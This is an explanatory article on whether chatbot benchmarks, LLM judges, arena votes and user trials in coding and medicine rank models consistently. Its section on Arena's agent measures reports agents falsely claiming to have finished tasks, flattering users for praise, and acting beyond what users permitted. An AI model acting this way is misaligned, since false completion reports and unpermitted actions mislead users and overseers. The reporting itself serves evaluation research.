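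A statistical model predicted each chatbot's human ratings fairly well after learning from the other three. The researchers warn against overinterpreting this result, since the model used about 150 benchmark scores but learned from only three chatbots. It is also much easier to predict ratings for a 34-billion-parameter Llama from smaller and larger Llamas than to predict ratings for another company's chatbot.

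The exceptions were safety prompts and prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, where human ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers, or that safety tests may be poor. On these prompts, someone who chose models by MMLU score would have tended to pick the ones people rated worse.

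### Weaker agreement among newer models

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement using a later version of Arena-Hard. This version has 500 hard questions on subjects such as software and mathematics, and 250 creative writing requests. Benchmarks like this usually save money by comparing every model with the same opponent, called the anchor. The researchers tried each of 22 models as the anchor and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's.

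With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. That average means the judge and the voters ranked about 74% of the pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. Mid-strength anchors generally worked best.

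Choosing a better anchor doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers dropped the anchor and had five judges compare all 231 pairs of models directly, tau with Arena's ranking was still only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge.

Switching from Spearman correlation to Kendall's tau explains little of the drop from the 2024 figures. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a tau of about 0.88, still far above 0.48.

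The narrower range of models probably explains more. The models in the study rank between about 96th and 298th on the list of 427 that Arena (2026) published on 22 November. The study did not include the early chatbots near the bottom of that list, which almost any test would rank last.

Random error in the judging is not the main reason the judge's rankings differed from the voters'. The judge was fairly reliable, since rankings from different anchors agreed closely with the same judge's ranking from all pairs, with an average tau of 0.90. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because Arena-Hard leaves out most everyday requests. Some may also arise because Arena's default ranking adjusts for length and formatting, while the judges' rankings apparently did not. The study doesn't separate these causes.

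Closely matched models are hard to rank even if the judge's verdicts are taken as correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a model that wins 55% of decisive comparisons takes 617 prompts on which the two models' results differ. To yield that many, a benchmark needs about 1,000 prompts with the best anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3 as the anchor.

### Arena scores and the Epoch index

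LLM judges imitate voters, so benchmarks with right answers offer a more independent comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, much as the Bradley–Terry model combines votes. It estimates a capability c for each model, and a difficulty d and slope s for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

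The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index excludes arena ratings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so comparing it with Arena isn't circular.

Over the full history of chatbots, arena rankings and benchmark scores agree well. LLaMA-13B scores 100 on the index and ranks 426th on Arena's November list. The first GPT-4o scores 129 and ranks 236th, o3 scores 147 and ranks 119th, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162 and ranks sixth. The 2023 pair, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B, is still an exception. Vicuna-13B ranks 33 places above LLaMA-13B on Arena but scores slightly lower on the index, at 94, though the margins of error are too wide to tell which model scores higher.

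Models at the top of the Arena ranking can now have almost the same rating but clearly different benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly tied for first place on Arena in early September 2026, at 1507 and 1505. They were one point apart in another September listing (1506 and 1505) and on 22 November (1504 and 1503). In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6). The leading score in that data has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 7.5-point gap equals about six months of progress.

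In an earlier version of the index, the two models' intervals overlapped. But in that version even GPT-5, whose score Epoch AI defines as 150, had an interval from 147 to 156. Part of each interval's width therefore came from uncertainty about the scale, which would shift both models' scores together and preserve much of the gap between them.

Other leading models show a similar mismatch. The Arena scores below are from 22 October, as copied by LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks leaderboards. The Arena scores have 95% intervals, and the Epoch scores have 90% intervals.

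| Model | Arena score | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1503 (1499–1508) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1491 (1486–1496) | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1490 (1486–1494) | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1485 (1481–1489) | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1483 (1479–1488) | 154.1 (152.7–156.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1482 (1478–1485) | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) |

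Ten of the top 25 models in the October copy of the Arena ranking also have a score in the September index. Kendall's tau for these ten is 0.16, which means the two rankings put 26 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. With so few models, that is compatible with no relation between the rankings. Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, are a point apart on Arena but more than seven points apart on the index.

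### Whether the votes are at fault

The reverse of the 2023 argument, that votes fail to detect what benchmarks measure, would be too hasty a conclusion for the same reasons. Arena presents its text leaderboard as an answer to the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Two models can be equally good at that even if one is much better at mathematics or long programming tasks. If so, the tie is correct, and it is useful to know about because the models differ in price. Arena lists the median cost of a task as $0.07 for Opus 4.6 and $0.14 for Fable 5.

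Still, greater ability should affect the votes if visitors ask enough hard questions. Suppose Fable 5 beats Opus 4.6 in 80% of battles on one prompt in twenty and in 50% on the rest. It would win 51.5% overall, a lead of about 10 points. Arena would probably have detected a lead of that size, since the September scores have margins of 5 and 4 points. So either Fable 5's advantage matters on fewer than one prompt in twenty, or voters don't notice it, or they like something else about Opus 4.6 enough to make up for it.

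Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat supports the last explanation. It came out almost four months after Opus 4.6 and scores nearly three points higher on the index, although the intervals overlap slightly. Arena voters can tell the two models apart but prefer Opus 4.6, whose November score is about 21 points above Opus 4.8's October score.

Arena votes also separate some models whose index scores are too close to tell apart. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 points on Arena, based on more than 40,000 votes each, while their Epoch intervals overlap almost completely. The lead is real but small, and implies that Fable 5 would win about 52.6% of their battles.

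Benchmarks don't agree on a single order either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch index at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts it five points below Fable 5.1 on the company's own index. GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's text leaderboard on 11 September, according to Arena's changelog, but was not in the top 15 on 22 November. Voters' tastes could explain its low rank there, but anyone judging that rank against benchmarks has to choose which benchmarks to treat as correct.

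A lead on Epoch AI's index also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Both kinds of ranking can hide how often a model invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance, which matters a great deal to some users. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

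Voters can rarely tell when a model is guessing. Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and neither model has the answer. One replies 1874, and the other replies that it doesn't know. The user can't tell that the date is invented, and may well vote for the model that seemed to answer her question. If both models guess and give different dates, she can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which.

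A model with a low guessing rate may also answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose model X answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 30, while model Y answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the other 50. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so X would lead by 55 (70 − 15) to 45 (50 − 5) despite its much higher guessing rate. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on this score in June 2026 with 40 points, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its gain mainly to higher accuracy. X might be a reasonable choice for someone who can easily check its answers, but Y might be better for someone who has to rely on them.

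## Studies of how well people do with the chatbot

Arenas and benchmarks both rate chatbots by their replies, but most people want a reply so they can do something with it, such as finish a program or decide whether to see a doctor. Measuring how well people do these things with a chatbot provides independent evidence about both kinds of ranking. The ideal study would randomly assign each person one of several chatbots, measure each group's results, and check whether benchmark scores or votes had predicted which groups did best. Few studies do all of this. A study of a single chatbot can't show that a ranking is wrong, though it can show that people do worse with the chatbot than it does alone.

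### Exam questions asked by real people

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested a benchmark by turning 396 MMLU questions into conversations. They recruited 650 people online and gave each person questions on mathematics, physics or moral judgement. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They could write to the chatbot however they liked, and earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

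The researchers also gave every question to each model alone, 50 times. In MMLU's usual five-shot, single-letter format, the models' accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer in their own words, the difference fell to 10 points. A tester could therefore remove about half of the benchmark's error by changing the answer format, without recruiting any users.

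Answering alone in its own words, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points. With real users, its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. The benchmark ranked the chatbots correctly but greatly overstated how much users would gain from the better one. Someone relying on it to decide whether to pay more for GPT-4o could easily make the wrong choice.

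The lead shrank because working with users hurt GPT-4o's results more than Llama's. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. Users copied the exam question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations.

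Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though GPT-4o always got it right alone. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user didn't use it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often after the user had left out information needed to solve the problem.

*ChatBench* tests the benchmark but not the arena, because its participants didn't vote. They also had no personal reason to want the answers, and the study can't show whether MMLU would correctly rank two models of similar strength, because the two it used were so far apart. Simulated users could make larger comparisons practical, but GPT-4o simulated people poorly at first because it made too few human mistakes. Training it on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real Llama users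 from 0.39 to 0.65. Letting Llama answer alone in its own words gave 0.61, so the simulator added little there. It helped more with GPT-4o, where the trained simulator reached 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the model alone.

### Medical decisions

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a larger experiment in 2025 with Rebecca Payne and others. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems from ten scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

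Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Users often gave the chatbot incomplete information and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. A high mark on a medical exam is poor evidence that the public will make good decisions with a chatbot. The study is weaker evidence on whether exam marks rank chatbots correctly, because none of the three clearly helped.

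Medical students made much better diagnoses with a chatbot's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a chatbot put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases and those without one in 32.4%. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a chatbot did so and none of those without one did. The students presumably knew which symptoms to mention and could recognise a plausible diagnosis, which members of the public often can't do.

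Doctors seem to gain less from chatbots than the models' own scores would suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and others in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of clinical consultations, the newer GPT-5.4 produced only modest gains, and the physicians it assisted still scored below the leading models alone. They averaged 1.8 exchanges with the assistant when they used it, and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Plans that included everything it recommended would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the assistant.

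However, people using a model don't always score lower than the model alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with 1,621 people in which the AI's answer, confidence and explanation appeared automatically. On the hardest of three tasks, people alone scored 58.2%, the AI alone 65.0% and the two together 69.3%. The combination also scored highest on the other two tasks. Nobody had to write a prompt, so the result fits the idea that much of the loss in the other studies happens when people describe their problem. But people did worse with the AI than without it on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong.

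### Programmers' preferences and their speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of measure with 243 programmers, most of them students, who had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models. Three completed code as the programmer typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. The static benchmark was HumanEval, which runs tests on short programs written by a model.

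The results for three families of model, with both kinds of help combined, were:

| Model | Change in time per task (seconds) | Suggestions accepted while typing | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | +10 | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −64 | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15% | 5.1 |

The changes are relative to programmers without AI, who averaged 400 seconds per task. Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model detectably raised the number of tasks people finished.

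The benchmark ranked these three families correctly but predicted the size of the benefit poorly. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7B, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, yet its users were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o, added later, gave no detectable further gain in speed. The benefit also varied by task. Programmers with a model spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself.

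Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, but the evidence comes largely from one model, CodeLlama-34B. Programmers using it worked faster than those using CodeLlama-7B but accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. The difference in acceptance could easily be chance, though, and programmers liked GPT-3.5 best of the three models and worked fastest with it. They also had good reasons to complain about CodeLlama-34B, which took about 10 seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the others, and wrote some completions in the wrong programming language.

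Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful than completions, though they worked about equally fast with either. This is clearer evidence that people can like one kind of help more without working faster with it. None of these measures is quite an arena vote, since each programmer used only one model and never compared two answers. Whether programmers kept a suggestion was a better sign of time saved than whether they accepted it. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34B stayed in the program more often than those from CodeLlama-7B, which matches the pattern in time saved.

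### Feeling faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who use a chatbot for hours learn how much it helps them. The researchers, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

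Before each task, the developers estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about the effect of AI.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a sensible reason to prefer it even if it is slower. But the developers had been asked about time, and they said AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

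This trial compared AI with no AI, so it tests neither benchmark nor arena rankings. It does undermine the assumption, often made when reading arena rankings, that users can tell what helps them. An arena voter has much less evidence to judge by than a developer who has just spent two hours on a task.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR trial with one in which freelance programmers completed a small, self-contained task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35%. Because people err in both directions, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct their impressions, which need checking against measured results.

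The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took 4% less time for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI or don't submit the tasks where it would help most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

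Self-reports are much more optimistic than either experiment. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers to several versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. AI had improved since that trial, so some of the difference between its results and the survey's may be real. However, METR inspected the public work behind two of the most extreme claims and was confident that both were exaggerated.

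### Paid projects completed by agents

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and others introduced in October 2025, is based on finished work rather than users' impressions. It tests AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project comes with a brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

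At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference of about 20 points is well beyond chance.

People still judge the work, but under better conditions than arena voters. They have the client's brief and a professional's version to compare with, and they must decide whether the work is good enough, not just which of two attempts they prefer. They could still miss a hidden error in a well-presented report. The index also doesn't measure how well an agent works with a user. An agent might save an architect days of work even if it fails on its own, and one that passes might be hard to direct when the brief is vague.

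### Arena's measures of agents

Arena, which sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks, has moved part of its own ranking away from votes. In its Agent Mode, a user hands over a task such as building a website, and a single unnamed model works on it, sometimes over hundreds of turns. The site chooses the model at random. As Arena defined them in November 2026, four signals count equally:

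- **Task completion:** whether the user's last click on the task approves or disapproves of the result.
- **Praise against complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the next response satisfies a user who has corrected the agent.
- **Bash reliability:** how quickly the agent gets back to a working command after its own mistake in the command line.

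For each signal, Arena calculates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. The average of these differences is the model's net improvement. For example, a model that beats the average by 6 points on task completion, 2 on praise and 4 on steerability, and matches it on bash reliability, has a net improvement of (6 + 2 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3 points. As in the chatbot ranking, Arena uses weights to correct for uneven assignment. It also counts recent sessions more heavily.

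Random assignment is a strength, as it is in battles, but the site may switch models when a reply looks likely to break the session, which could hide some of an unreliable model's failures. Arena (2026) also has far more data than any of the trials, with 1.79 million sessions and 49 models by 13 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had a net improvement of 12.19% at $1.78 a task, while GPT-5.5 at its second-highest listed setting had 7.73% at $0.74.

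Three of the four signals still come from users, however. The original version Arena described had a fifth, which counted attempts to use tools that don't exist. Removing it raised the share of the score that comes from users' reactions from 60% to 75%. These users are better informed than voters in a battle, since they can open the website and see whether it works. But someone who can't check a financial analysis may approve a wrong one, and an agent that flatters its user may earn more praise for the same work.

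An agent can also falsely claim to have finished a task. If it says that it ran the tests when it didn't, and a trusting user clicks "approve", the session counts as a success on task completion. Arena found that agents occasionally presented incomplete work as complete, which it called "bluffing". Its newer Alignment Index covers three kinds of failure: actions beyond what the user asked for or permitted, statements attributed to the user that the evidence contradicts, and false claims that a task is complete. Arena introduced the index with 27 models and 90,000 sessions.

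Under these definitions, a failure counts even if the user never notices it. The record of a session can show that a test never ran, even if the user believed it had. The record is less useful for deciding whether a vague request to "clean up" a folder allowed the agent to delete files, and it can't show that a finished legal summary is correct. The index is therefore a useful check on the agent's conduct, but it doesn't establish that the agent's work is good.

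### Why close chatbots are hard to compare

Trials with people are expensive, and most are too small to tell good chatbots apart. In *The RealHumanEval*, the time per task had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, and most groups had 25 to 35 people. If that spread applies to each person's average, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 30 is about 77 seconds. Confirming an 18-second difference, like the one between the time saved with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4o, would take about 550 people per model.

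The studies also tested few models, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them. *ChatBench* tested two, and the medical experiment with the public tested three. A newer chatbot that asks for missing symptoms might avoid many of the failures in that experiment, but the physicians' results with GPT-5.4 are a reason not to assume so. None of these trials compared groups using two chatbots ranked next to each other near the top of a leaderboard, so they don't show whether a lead of ten points in an arena or two points on a benchmark helps users.

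Such a trial would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second experiment, in which developers dropped out because they didn't want to work without AI. In a comparison of two chatbots, everyone would have one. Arena already assigns agents at random to people with work to do. For programming tasks, it could also run hidden tests on the finished code and compare the results with the users' clicks.
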